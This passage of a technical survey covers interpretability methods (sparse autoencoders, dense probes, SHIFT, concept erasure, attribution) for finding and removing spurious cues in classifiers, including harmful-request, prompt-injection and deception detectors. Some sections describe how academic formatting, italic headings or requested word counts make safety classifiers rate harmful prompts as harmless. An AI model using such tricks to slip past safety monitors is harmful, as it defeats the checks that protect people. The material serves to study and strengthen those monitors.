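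Ready-made tests exist for some common cues. XSTest includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious prompts wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of these questions. Results can depend on the test, though. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, probes for harmful requests clearly beat a words-only classifier on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts.

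Kale and Vishwanath had to build their own test, which paired each attack with a "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the planted text, and a "look-alike", in which a harmless notice replaced the attacker's request but kept its formatting. In applications seen in training, the probes flagged a median of 80% of the twins and 98% of the look-alikes. The probes had also learned something real, because they still ranked attacks above their twins with a median AUROC of 0.87. Kale and Vishwanath found this without a dictionary, by asking how the benchmark's positive and negative examples differed.

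### Faults that features have exposed

The best-known case is Anthropic's bioweapons classifier. Bricken and colleagues trained it on synthetic prompts and often found that a feature for academic formatting had a large weight towards "harmless". The feature fired on 10% to 15% of the prompts in three synthetic datasets, and a large majority of those prompts were harmless. When the researchers added three versions of this formatting to 300 harmful prompts, both the SAE classifier and the dense classifier rated almost all of the modified prompts harmless.

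The effect on the dense classifier matters most. That classifier had never used the dictionary, but it had learned from the same flawed data as the classifier that did, so a feature that exposed the flaw in one also exposed it in the other.

Bricken and colleagues compared this with a search that used no features. They took the raw dimensions with the largest weights, read the examples on which those dimensions were most active, and built a second set of additions from phrases in those examples. These additions changed far fewer verdicts. But the comparison is weak because single raw dimensions are hard to interpret. Reading the texts that the whole dense classifier scored as most harmless would have been a stronger comparison.

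Smith and colleagues at DeepMind found a simpler case when they compared harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca. One of the features that best separated the two sets seemed to respond to question marks. They checked the data and found that every harmful example was an instruction, while some harmless ones were questions. A probe trained on this data could have learned to treat any question as safe. They also found other accidental differences in formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets.

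Anyone could have found the question marks by counting them, but nobody had thought to. Smith and colleagues doubted they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes, unless they had read through the data by hand. They also conceded that a simpler method might have worked, because Kantamneni and colleagues had by then found one.

Kantamneni and colleagues developed that method while studying a dataset of texts written by people and by ChatGPT. One feature separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82. GPT-4o had labelled it as responding to statistical or numerical data, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers checked the last token of each text and found that AI texts more often ended in a full stop and human texts in a space. Their probes read only the last token, so they could easily learn this accidental difference.

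They then looked for the same cue without the SAE. They ran an ordinary dense probe over 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of general text, and listed the highest-scoring tokens, which were also punctuation. This search needs only the probe and ordinary text, and it would have been enough to prompt the researchers to re-examine the ends of their documents.

Their other case concerned wrong labels. CoLA is a standard collection of English sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text often fired on sentences CoLA marked as grammatical, and many of those were in fact ungrammatical. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority verdict contradicted CoLA's label for a quarter of them. That may overstate the error rate, since native speakers in an earlier check disagreed with only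 13% of the labels.

Logistic regression on raw activations exposed the errors too. When it confidently judged a sentence ungrammatical against its label, it was usually right. But on the mislabelled sentences in a held-out set, the single feature was right more often than an SAE probe with 128 features, which was right much more often than logistic regression. This is plausible because an SAE is trained without the labels, so it cannot learn their mistakes. All three were about equally accurate on the whole held-out set, so the feature must have done worse where the labels were right. Someone looking for labelling errors can accept that, because a person will check each suspicious sentence anyway.

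### One blended pattern or several cues

Kantamneni and colleagues also give the best argument against their own simpler method, the dense probe. It has one direction, so a search through ordinary text shows only the strongest pattern along it, whereas an SAE probe lists separate features with their weights.

Suppose a dense probe's score is roughly

1.0 × poison + 0.6 × step-by-step request + 0.3 × no question mark

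and each of these patterns can reach a strength of 5 in ordinary text. A text with only the third pattern scores at most 1.5, so every text with a poison strength above 1.5 ranks higher. An engineer who reads the top hundred texts will see poison again and again and may never learn that the probe penalises prompts without questions. That cue can still turn a borderline prompt into a false alarm.

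In their post about the paper, Kantamneni and Engels say they expect the search to fail on some datasets for this reason, for example when the spurious cue is only the second or third most important pattern. An engineer could set aside the texts about poison and search again, and could also read the lowest-scoring texts to find cues for "harmless". The punctuation case does not show whether this would work, because the spurious cue there was the strongest pattern.

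The two researchers found the work considerably easier with the SAE than with ordinary methods, because public tools such as Neuronpedia, a website that displays features with their labels and examples, already existed. They suggest that SAEs might win a contest to do a lot of this work in a short time. This is a good reason to use an SAE that somebody else has already trained and labelled, but a much weaker reason to train a new one.

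### Discovering what nobody thought to look for

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, generalize from such cases. They accept that SAEs often do worse than simple methods when the researcher names a concept in advance, as in detecting mentions of dogs or making a chatbot less sycophantic. But they argue that SAEs are especially useful for discovering concepts the researcher hasn't named. For example, researchers might ask which properties of a headline attract readers. An SAE supplies a long list of candidates, and the researchers keep those that predict readership.

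This would explain why a flawed dictionary can still be useful. A detector that relies on a feature makes a mistake whenever the feature fails to fire. But a researcher who uses the feature only as a hint can name the concept, label the data for it directly and discard the activations. The researcher can then use the labels to check whether the hint was right. Peng and colleagues include finding spurious cues among their recommended uses.

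The question-mark example fits Peng and colleagues' argument well. Smith and colleagues were not looking for punctuation, and once they had the idea, they could check it without an SAE. But the argument also counts against SAE detectors, because a detector of harmful requests acts on a concept that somebody has already named. Peng and colleagues do not rule out SAEs becoming useful for such tasks, but their argument does not depend on it.

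They also claim that simpler methods are less suited to discovery, but the evidence is mixed. The most favourable evidence comes from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Jiang, Sun and colleagues hid ten texts with an odd combination of properties, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. They recovered the planted combinations by looking for pairs of features that often occurred together although their labels had little in common. A language model that read the texts and listed correlations found the combinations only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

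Jiang and colleagues then applied the method to 10,000 examples from the training data of Tulu 3, an open chatbot. Features for maths and lists in the prompts often occurred with a feature for "hope" in the responses, because many answers to maths problems ended with the stock phrase "I hope it is correct". They wrote new prompts that varied one property at a time, and found that the chatbot had learned to add the phrase when a problem had several parts and involved a character. It sometimes did so even for programming questions. The language-model method had missed the correlation. In a separate task, comparing whole datasets, language models cost two to eight times as much as the SAE.

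*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods for finding differences between the answers of two chatbots. One selected SAE features that fired more often on one chatbot's answers. The other had a language model describe the differences between pairs of answers and then grouped the descriptions. Their hypotheses were about equally accurate but of different kinds. When one version of Gemini used more tables, the SAE method's hypothesis was that it used more vertical bars and hyphens, while the language model's was that it used more tables.

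Only the language model detected that one chatbot's answers were far shorter, averaging 68 tokens against 496. Length was one of the main cues that Kale and Vishwanath found in the injection data. A list of features may therefore be good at exposing question marks and stock phrases but miss a property of the whole text, so an engineer should count tokens before examining features.

Ravuru and Srivastava also use a language model, but have it write each suspected cue as a short program that returns true or false. The program can check every text in the dataset, and its code shows exactly what the cue is. They tried this on a large set of online comments labelled for toxicity. The ten single words most associated with toxicity were all insults, but the programs also picked out mentions of six of the eight demographic groups that the dataset's creators had marked by hand. Such mentions are a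 known source of false alarms in toxicity detectors. However, these programs cannot express cues such as tone or topic, which an SAE feature might capture.

A feature list may also be hard to reproduce. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat work by Movva and colleagues on which features of chatbot answers people prefer. The researchers rebuilt the SAE with 32 features and tried several models to supply its inputs, but had difficulty recovering the reported features. This matters less for discovery than for a detector, because each hint still has to pass a test. But it does mean that a clean list from one SAE is weak evidence that the data has no other spurious cues.

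### Checking the data with another model's dictionary

Smith and colleagues point out that the SAE doesn't have to come from the model that the detector will monitor. An engineer could run the training prompts through a small open model that already has an SAE, such as Gemma 2, fix the faults in them that the SAE's features expose, and then train a detector on a larger model. This works because the question marks are in the data, whichever model processes it. Jiang and colleagues take this approach throughout, using Llama 3.3 70B and a public SAE with about 65,000 features as a "reader" for text from many other models.

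An engineer therefore needs the SAE only once, to clean the training data, and can then use a dense probe for the detector, as DeepMind did.

However, another model's dictionary can show only that a cue exists in the data, not that the detector relies on it. Ravuru and Srivastava tested this difference on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. They found ten cues in the training data, had a language model rewrite examples to remove each cue but keep the meaning, and measured how much the classifier's prediction changed. BERT relied on nine of the cues and RoBERTa on six. One of the strongest correlations in the data, between "always" or "every" in one sentence and "never" or "no" in the other, affected neither model.

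An SAE probe has a modest advantage here, because its weights show which features it uses and how much. To learn what a dense probe relies on, the engineer has to edit prompts and measure how the score changes, which is worth doing for an SAE probe too. The case for using the watched model's own dictionary is clearest when the fault is in the model itself. There is no reason to expect another model's features to react to a backdoor trigger that looks like ordinary text, such as the year 2024 in Kumar's experiment.

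### When a predictive cue is spurious

A test can show that a detector relies on a cue, but not whether it should. The detectors of AI-written peer reviews that Dugan and colleagues built were almost perfect, which made the researchers suspect that they had learned accidental features of the data. They listed the features that moved the score most in one of their detectors. Some were very lopsided:

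| Feature label (shortened) | Pushes towards | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double colons after bold section headings | AI | 11 | 54,293 |
| The word "potential" | AI | 15,012 | 92,929 |
| "See" as a pointer to another passage | Human | 42,744 | 755 |
| Closing bracket followed by a full stop | Human | 45,779 | 30 |

Dugan and colleagues argue that there is a good case for using a formatting quirk if AI-written text consistently has it in every setting. They are therefore unsure that an engineer should delete the heading pattern, even though it has nothing to do with a review's quality or content. The final full stop in the ChatGPT dataset is harder to defend, because many people also end their texts with one.

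Whether the feature is spurious depends on where somebody will use the detector. If a conference wants to catch reviewers who paste in GPT-4o's answers unchanged, the heading pattern is excellent evidence. But if the submission form strips out formatting, the feature will never fire, and the detector will miss reviews that it would otherwise have caught. If the conference gives reviewers a template with the same headings, the feature will fire on honest reviews. The pattern could also be useless against a newer model that formats its reviews differently.

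Other cues are easier to judge. When Dugan and colleagues used Google's published SAEs to detect AI text of any kind, the top features included HTML code and standard software-licence text. These probably reflect where the human and AI documents came from, so a detector that relies on them could fail on an ordinary essay. The academic formatting in Anthropic's data is also a bad cue almost anywhere, because anyone can add it to a harmful request.

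To decide about the headings, the conference could count them in recent reviews that it knows people wrote. If they appear in none of 300 such reviews, their true rate among human reviewers is probably below 1%. However, it is hard to know who wrote a recent review. Reviews from before ChatGPT are safely human, but they may not reflect the forms and habits of today's reviewers.

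## Removing a spurious cue

An engineer who has found a spurious cue can stop the detector from using it by setting the corresponding feature to zero and leaving the rest of the classifier alone, by setting the feature to zero and retraining the classifier, or by changing the training data so that the cue no longer predicts the label. Unlike dismissing alarms in groups, all three methods change the detector.

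Each of them can go wrong, as the probe that flagged the gardener shows. Its academic formatting feature has a weight of −1.1, so anyone can lower a harmful request's score by asking for italic headings.

Setting the feature to zero closes this loophole. But the gardener's prompt also has academic formatting, and without the feature its score rises from 0.45 to 1.0, which makes the false alarm worse. Scores also rise for every other harmless prompt with such formatting, and the invented training set has 240 harmless prompts of this kind and 40 harmful ones. The engineer should at least choose a new threshold. Zeroing also fails if the probe spreads the cue over several features. If a feature for requested word counts also has a negative weight, an attacker can ask for 2,000 words instead of italics.

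Retraining lets the other weights adjust, but formatting still predicts the labels. Suppose the L1 penalty had set the word-count feature's weight to zero because that feature fired on nearly the same prompts as the formatting feature. Once the formatting feature is removed, retraining will probably give the word-count feature a large negative weight, and the detector will have the same fault. The engineer would have to inspect the new weights, remove the substitute and train again, perhaps several times.

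Changing the training data can remove a spurious cue without a search for every feature that stands in for it. In the training set, 24% of harmless prompts and 4% of harmful ones have academic formatting, so adding it to 200 harmful prompts that lack it makes the rates equal. Formatting and the features that stand in for it then no longer predict the label. This also works for a dense probe. It fails when nobody can make the missing examples, or when the edits introduce a new cue, such as the same final sentence in all 200 prompts.

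### SHIFT and the Bias in Bios task

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) proposes SHIFT, a method for cases where every available example contains the cue. A person reads the features behind a classifier's decisions and removes those unrelated to the task.

The SHIFT experiment used Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies. In the training set, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. The test set had equal numbers of men and women in each profession. A classifier could get every training example right by learning either gender or profession, and the labels didn't show which one the researchers wanted.

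The classifier was a dense probe on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and used activations averaged over all tokens. On the test set, it named the right profession 61.9% of the time, but its answers matched the person's gender ("professor" for men, "nurse" for women) 87.4% of the time. These figures imply that it classified about 99% of male professors and female nurses correctly, but only about a quarter of female professors and male nurses.

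SHIFT then took four steps:

1. The researchers measured how much each feature affected the probe's loss, −log(probability of the correct label). A feature's effect is the loss with the feature set to zero minus the loss without any change. Running the model separately for every feature would take too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients at ten points between the feature's real strength and zero. The features came from SAEs throughout the model, and 67 of them had effects above the cut-off.

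2. They read the texts on which each feature fired most strongly and the words whose probability it affected most. Many features simply detected gendered pronouns or names. One fired on words about women in women's biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely. Another fired on nursing words such as "RN".

3. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to profession and set them to zero inside the model. They removed the feature for women and kept the one for nursing.

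4. They retrained the probe on the edited model's activations, using the same biased training set.

The table shows results on the balanced test set, in percent. The ideal value in the gender column is 50, and "worst group" is the classifier's lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
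| SHIFT, no retraining | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Retraining did not undo the repair, though it easily could have, because gender still predicted every training label and the new probe could have picked up any remaining trace of it. The match with gender fell slightly, and the probe became as accurate as one trained on balanced data. The features the researchers chose also worked at least as well as features chosen automatically using gender labels. The researchers gave up on choosing neurons by hand because almost none were readable.

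The concept bottleneck is a rival method that needs neither a dictionary nor gender labels. It compares each biography with 20 task-related words, such as "hospital" and "dissertation", and trains a classifier on the 20 similarities alone. It did worse than SHIFT on Pythia. On the larger Gemma 2 2B, it reached 90.2%, while SHIFT reached only 76.0% before retraining because removing the features damaged the classifier. Retraining raised SHIFT to 95.0%.

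The experiment was easier for SHIFT than ordinary use would be, because the researchers who judged the features knew that they had built the training set around gender. SHIFT also edits the model at many points before the layer that the probe reads, which changes the model's later computations. Doing this to a chatbot would change its answers, so the detector would need its own edited copy of the model. Running that copy would take far more compute than an ordinary dense probe.

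### Deleting the words instead

The Alignment Forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that this task is too simple to show that SAEs are useful. It describes a much simpler repair, which is to delete pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and then train an ordinary probe on the remaining text. That probe reached 93.7% on profession and 89.2% on the worst group, slightly better than SHIFT with retraining. However, the same method reached only 86.5% at the layer that Marks and colleagues had used.

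The post also examines which of the 55 features contributed to the improvement. Ten came from the embeddings, the model's first representation of each token, where a feature can respond only to individual tokens, not their context. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% on profession and 72.3% on the worst group. Removing the other 45 instead gave 84% and 58.5%. The later features also helped, but a short word list could have provided most of SHIFT's benefit. On another model, a probe trained on embeddings alone reached 92.7% after the same deletions, so the task hardly requires a language model.

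Marks took this as a sign that the task was easier than expected, and became less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones. But Marks had always thought SHIFT's achievement was removing a cue that an engineer already knows about, without labelled data that isolate it, rather than discovering the gender cue. Marks knew of only one other technique that could remove a cue without such data, the concept bottleneck.

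This use of SAEs differs from discovery, the main use Peng and colleagues recommend. Marks guessed that discovering unexpected problems accounts for only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability, and that most of the value lies in overseeing a model's behavior when no data can isolate the unwanted part. For example, a model may have learned to output either what it represents as true or what it predicts people will believe. These outputs are the same on every question where people already know the answer, and no list of words distinguishes them.

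Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would arise in practice if engineers put as much effort into making the missing data as into interpretability. That doubt seems justified so far for detectors of harmful requests, because a script or a language model can add or remove question marks, academic formatting and final full stops in an afternoon. Marks's argument is stronger for detectors of deception, because it is hard to make examples that are certainly deceptive. According to the forum post, using SHIFT to improve an existing deception probe would conclusively prove that the method is useful.

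### Erasing a concept from raw activations

Most methods for removing a cue need the labels that SHIFT does without. Linear concept erasure, which works on raw activations and needs no dictionary, shows why. In its simplest form, the engineer averages the activations of examples with the cue, subtracts the average of examples without it, and calls the difference d. Every activation vector x then loses its component along d:

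x′ = x − ((x·d) / (d·d)) d

Afterwards, both groups have the same average, so any linear probe gives them the same average score. A refinement called LEACE does this with the smallest possible change to the activations. A commenter in the thread with Marks's reply had compared several methods of finding directions, and reported that the difference between averages worked very well for classifying inputs and for changing a model's behaviour.

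The hard part is choosing the two groups. Suppose activations have two dimensions, one for gender (0 for men, 1 for women) and one for profession (0 for professors, 1 for nurses). In the biased training set, male professors are at (0, 0) and female nurses at (1, 1). The difference between them is (1, 1), and erasing it moves both groups to (0, 0), which leaves nothing to distinguish the professions. If the engineer also has some examples of female professors, at (1, 0), they can compare those with the male professors instead. The difference is then (1, 0), and erasing it removes gender but keeps profession.

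An SAE can separate gender from profession because it learned its features from general text, in which many professors are women. Both SHIFT and erasure rely on information from outside the training set to do this. An engineer using SHIFT gets that information by reading the SAE's features, while one using erasure gets it by labelling examples.

Labelling looks easier for a cue like academic formatting. The engineer can take a few hundred harmless prompts, add formatting to a copy of each, and subtract the plain prompts' average activations from the formatted copies'. Each pair differs only in formatting, so the resulting direction has little to do with harm. Once the engineer erases that direction, a retrained linear probe will give the plain and formatted copies the same average score, whichever features the formatting activates, so the probe cannot use the word-count feature as a substitute.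 Erasure may still remove some useful signal if the model represents formatting and harmlessness in overlapping directions, but zeroing a feature carries the same risk.

Marks and colleagues did not compare SHIFT with erasure, because they assume a setting where the necessary labels do not exist. Their results therefore cannot show whether SHIFT would beat erasure if an engineer spent an hour making labeled examples.

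### Later benchmarks

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turned SHIFT into an automatic test, and SAEBench, a standard suite of SAE benchmarks, now includes a version called spurious correlation removal. As *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains, a score of 1 means that removing features recovers all the accuracy lost to the cue, and 0 means that it recovers none:

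score = (accuracy after removal − biased accuracy) / (unbiased accuracy − biased accuracy)

The original SHIFT result on Pythia, without retraining, corresponds to a score of (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. Benchmark scores are much lower. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested a widely used dictionary of about 65,000 features for Gemma 2 2B. Removing ten features gave a score of 0.174, and removing 500 gave 0.351, which means it recovered only about a third of the lost accuracy.

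The benchmark task is slightly different. It uses an SAE at one layer, does not retrain the probe, and averages over two datasets. It also selects the features that most affect a second probe, trained on labels for the cue itself, instead of having a person read the features. Marks wants to do without these labels, so a high score would not show that SHIFT works when they are unavailable.

Chanin also found that the score is a poor measure of a dictionary's quality. On artificial activations with known features, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. On Gemma, scores for removing 500 features fell as SAE training continued. Chanin advises researchers to stop using the benchmark. The earlier paper found that scores rose on average during training, but it removed 50 features at a time. The low scores still describe what happened to those biased probes, but they don't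 show whether a better dictionary would help, since better dictionaries sometimes score worse.

### Suppressing distractors in an inspection system

De Santis and colleagues tested cue removal on detectors for defects in manufactured objects. A glossy reflection may make a normal can look unusual, so the engineer wants the detector to ignore reflections but still flag dents.

Their detector, PatchCore, stores the activations of image patches from normal photographs. It compares each patch of a new image with the most similar stored patch and bases the anomaly score on the distance between them. De Santis and colleagues trained a small SAE on the differences themselves:

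r = z − m

where z is the new patch's activation vector and m is its nearest normal match. Each SAE had only 64 features, at most four of them active on any patch, so it was far cheaper than a dictionary for a language model.

GPT-5.6 Sol then looked at patches where each feature fired strongly and similar patches where it did not. It described each feature and labelled it "anomaly", "distractor" or "uncertain", which cost about $3 for all 64 features. On average, it labelled 41 features as distractors and 22 as anomalies. The researchers set the distractor features to zero, multiplied the anomaly features by a factor between 1 and 5, and added the reconstruction error back. PatchCore then scored the edited patches as usual.

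They compared this with several controls that used the same calibration images. In one they added the normal images to PatchCore's memory, in another they trained a linear probe on labelled normal and defective images, and in a third they edited random features. In the "calibration-guided" control, they ignored what features looked like and treated a feature as a distractor if its AUROC on the calibration images was below 0.5, and as an anomaly if it was above. The table gives average AUROCs. The shifted images show real changes in lighting, background and object position.

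| Method | Ordinary images, 40 categories | Shifted images, 3 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Original PatchCore | 0.8724 | 0.6069 |
| More normal images in memory | 0.8751 | 0.6131 |
| Linear probe | 0.7872 | 0.6482 |
| Random features, both edits | 0.8545 | 0.6062 |
| Calibration-guided, both edits | 0.8811 | 0.5638 |
| Model's labels, distractors suppressed | 0.8808 | 0.6496 |
| Model's labels, both edits | 0.8857 | 0.6599 |

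On ordinary images, removing distractors raised the AUROC by less than 0.01, and also amplifying the anomaly features raised it further by about half that gain. Choosing features by their calibration AUROC did nearly as well, so the descriptions added little. Suppressing the same number of random features, without amplifying any, barely changed the AUROC, which was 0.8716. The detector evidently tolerates a lot of editing, so a small drop after removing a feature is weak evidence that the feature mattered.

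The shifted images are a better test of the case for explanation. On these images, calibration-guided editing made the detector worse and editing by the model's labels made it better, even though both used the same images and SAE. One would expect this result if some features predicted defects only in the calibration images, and the model's labels reflected what a feature showed rather than how well it happened to predict defects.

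However, the evidence comes from only three kinds of object, and about four fifths of the improvement comes from circuit boards. The edits raised the detector's AUROC on circuit boards from 0.394, which is worse than guessing, to 0.521, which is barely better. The linear probe came close to the edited detector's average on shifted images and clearly beat the edited detector on metal parts.

The method also needs examples of defects. Half of each calibration set was anomalous images, usually about ten per category in the 40-category test. The set for shifted images was larger, with a median of 150 images in all. The researchers used these images to train the SAE and to choose the amplification factor. Operators usually choose an anomaly detector because they have only trusted inputs, and in that case they could not follow this procedure. But the linear probe did poorly on ordinary images,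 which suggests that a handful of defects may be more useful for editing a detector than for training one from scratch.

### Removals that did not help

Bricken and colleagues tried the second option by zeroing the academic formatting feature in their bioweapons classifier and retraining. Performance fell on most of their test sets, but not on two of the synthetic sets, and it stayed about the same on the human-written set.

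They took the drop as a sign that several of their datasets share the same accidental pattern, which is plausible. If formatting also predicts harmlessness in the test data, a classifier that stops using it will score worse there, even if it has become better at detecting bioweapons requests. An engineer who judged the repair by those scores would therefore put the cue back. The human-written set is more informative, and the repair made no difference on it. A direct test would be to add formatting to harmful prompts again and check whether the retrained classifier still rates them harmless, but the write-up doesn't report one.

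Kantamneni and colleagues tried removing suspicious features from SAE probes that did badly on unfamiliar data. For each of three tasks, they started with eight features and trained probes on progressively fewer, dropping the ones o1 had ranked least relevant first. On the unfamiliar data, a probe with only the top feature had a higher AUROC than the eight-feature probe on two tasks, by 0.024 at recognising the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 on a task from GLUE, a standard set of language tests. For the third task, recognising politicians among historical figures, they report a rise of 0.077 but conclude that the task needs all eight features, which would make sense only if the AUROC had fallen.

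The two clear gains are small compared with what the probes had lost on unfamiliar data, so Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that spurious features were not the main problem. The top-ranked feature for the first task was the living-room feature that does not fire on French. Its label was relevant, so pruning by label kept it. When the researchers had the phrase translated into 15 languages, the feature responded most strongly to the English version.

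Pruning cannot help when a relevant feature fails to fire. An engineer who needs the detector to work in French has to find another feature that responds to the French phrase, or collect French examples and train a probe on the raw activations.

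## Explaining a dense probe without a dictionary

An engineer who trains a probe on raw activations gives up the list of features but can still divide the probe's score in other ways that don't require an SAE. Some methods divide it among the words of the prompt, and others among the parts of the network or the training examples.

### Shares for single words

A mean-pooled probe averages the activations of all T tokens before scoring them, so its score is

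score = b + Σₜ (w·xₜ) / T

For a mean-pooled probe, each token's share of the score, (w·xₜ)/T, is exact and takes almost no extra computation. An attention-pooled probe's score also splits into per-token shares, aₜ(xₜ·v), although each weight aₜ depends on the other tokens too. Splitting a last-token probe's score is useless because the last token gets all of it.

Suppose a mean-pooled probe flags another question from the gardener: "How much slug poison would harm a dog?" The probe's constant b is −1.5 and its threshold is zero. The numbers below are invented, and each word counts as one token. The last column gives the score after the reviewer swaps in a harmless word and reruns the network.

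| Word | Share | Swapped for | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How | 0.00 | | |
| much | 0.05 | | |
| slug | 0.10 | | |
| poison | 0.50 | food | −0.6 |
| would | 0.10 | | |
| harm | 0.40 | help | 0.1 |
| a | 0.20 | | |
| dog | 0.65 | hedge | −0.1 |

The shares add up to 2.0, which gives a score of 0.5 and an alarm. "Dog" has the largest share, although the word itself is harmless, because a token's activation also reflects the text before it. By the last word, the network has processed a question about poisoning an animal. Even "a" gets 0.20 this way. The shares show where the probe detected the evidence, which may be several words after the text that caused it. Replacing "poison" lowers the score by 1.1, more than twice that word's share, because "poison" also raised the shares of the words after it.

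The reviewer learns that the alarm came from the subject of the question and would not have happened without the mention of poison. Neither column shows whether the probe responds to a wish to poison a dog or to any question about toxic doses. To find out, the reviewer can score a new sentence, such as "My dog ate slug poison, how much is dangerous?" If it scores just as high, the alarm is weak evidence of the user's intentions.

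Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, give a real example of this mixing. They trained probes for deception on pairs of conversations in which the assistant begins the same true statement, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". Only the system prompt (the operator's instructions to the model) differs, calling the assistant honest in one conversation and deceptive in the other. The probe scores only the tokens of the statement, so identical words get different scores only because of the text before them. A mean-pooled probe separated the held-out examples perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000.

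Deleting or replacing a span avoids this problem because it directly tests whether the span caused the alarm. Each test takes one forward pass, run only as far as the probed layer. A conversation of 3,000 tokens may have about 150 sentences, so testing every sentence takes about 150 passes, which is practical for an operator to run for one alarm but not for every input.

Deletion misleads when a text repeats itself. If a prompt mentions poison twice, removing either mention may leave the score unchanged, and both will look irrelevant. Shapley values deal with this by averaging a span's effect over combinations of the other spans being present or absent. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (2025), a survey, describes several attempts to estimate them for language models. Ten spans have 1,024 combinations and thirty have over a billion, so the estimates have to use a sample of the combinations.

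### Gradients

Gradients estimate the effect of every token at once. Let eₜ be a token's embedding and s the probe's score. Gradient times input assigns the token

shareₜ = eₜ · ∂s/∂eₜ

at the cost of one forward and one backward pass. An engineer could also apply the formula to the activations that the probe uses. It then returns wᵢxᵢ for each dimension i, which is exact but unreadable.

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, so it can miss a cue whose effect has saturated. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attribution to choose tokens for steering a model, warns of this problem. Suppose the score s rises with the strength e of some cue until e reaches 1 and then stays flat, so that s = min(e, 1). If the cue has a strength of 2, the gradient is zero and so is the cue's share of the score, even though s would be zero without the cue.

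Integrated gradients solve this by adding up gradients along a straight path from a baseline input e′ to the real one:

shareₜ = (eₜ − e′ₜ) · ∫₀¹ ∂s(e′ + α(e − e′))/∂eₜ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so it averages 0.5. The share is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct. In general, the shares add up to s(e) − s(e′), the difference between the real score and the baseline's score, so an engineer can check the calculation by adding them up.

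Integrated gradients computes many gradients for each input to approximate an integral. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) used 50 steps per input to find the tokens that made small Phi-3 models classify a prompt as a test instead of real use. *GrAInS* found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it compared, so the extra computation may be worth it.

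The choice of baseline can change the explanation, as the variance floor did for anomaly detectors. With a baseline of 1 instead of 0, the cue in the example gets a share of zero. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that ordinary language models have no natural baseline, because they never learned to treat a vector of zeros or a padding token as missing information. The paper's own model does have a suitable baseline because it learned to predict tokens hidden behind a mask. For an ordinary chatbot, integrated gradients explain the difference between the prompt's score and the score of a meaningless input, using gradients taken along a path of blended embeddings that match no words.

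### Heads and layers

An engineer may also want to know which parts of the network raised the score. In a transformer, attention heads copy information between tokens, and MLP layers process each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running total, and the activation x that a probe uses is usually this total. The score therefore divides exactly:

w·x + b = b + w·(embedding) + Σ w·(head outputs) + Σ w·(MLP outputs)

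The split takes one forward pass, as long as the engineer saves the intermediate outputs.

Dividing the probe's score among heads is less reliable when the network normalises the sum of their outputs before the probe uses it. Suppose the probe's score is w·x/‖x‖ with w = (1, 0). Head A writes (3, 0) and head B writes (0, 4), so ‖x‖ is 5 and the score is 0.6. With the norm fixed at 5, head A contributes all 0.6 and head B contributes nothing. But removing head B reduces the norm to 3 and raises the score to 1.0, an effect that head B's share of zero does not predict. Scaling each dimension by a constant from the training data, as Bajwa and Poesio do for their logistic regression, does not cause this problem.

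*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) extends the split to the words of the prompt. Its probes predict how two things in a sentence are related, for example that a bridge crosses a river. They use activations at one position, just before the model names the second thing. A head's output there is a weighted sum of vectors from earlier tokens, so each head's share of the probe's score can be divided among those tokens. This gives a word-by-word explanation of a last-token probe without computing gradients or deleting words.

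Popovič and Färber trained their probes on the outputs of individual heads. These probes were easier to trace and more accurate than probes on the heads' combined output. When the probe had to choose among five relations after five examples of each, accuracy was 90% to 91% on four models, compared with 75% to 87% for the combined output. The word shares are still only partly causal, because the vector that a head copies from "bridge" already contains earlier text, and the calculation takes the head's attention weights as given. They also stress that the shares explain the probe's decision, not how the language model works.

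EleutherAI estimated how much each attention head affected a model's choice between "Yes" and "No", then built anomaly detectors to find inputs where these effects were unusual. On Mistral 7B, the best of these detectors had an average AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.871 for Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. Combining the two did not help much. An alarm could list the unusual heads, but heads have no labels, so an operator would learn little from the list. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces a probe's score to more readable parts, but only by replacing the MLP layers with a learned dictionary.

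### Training examples as explanations

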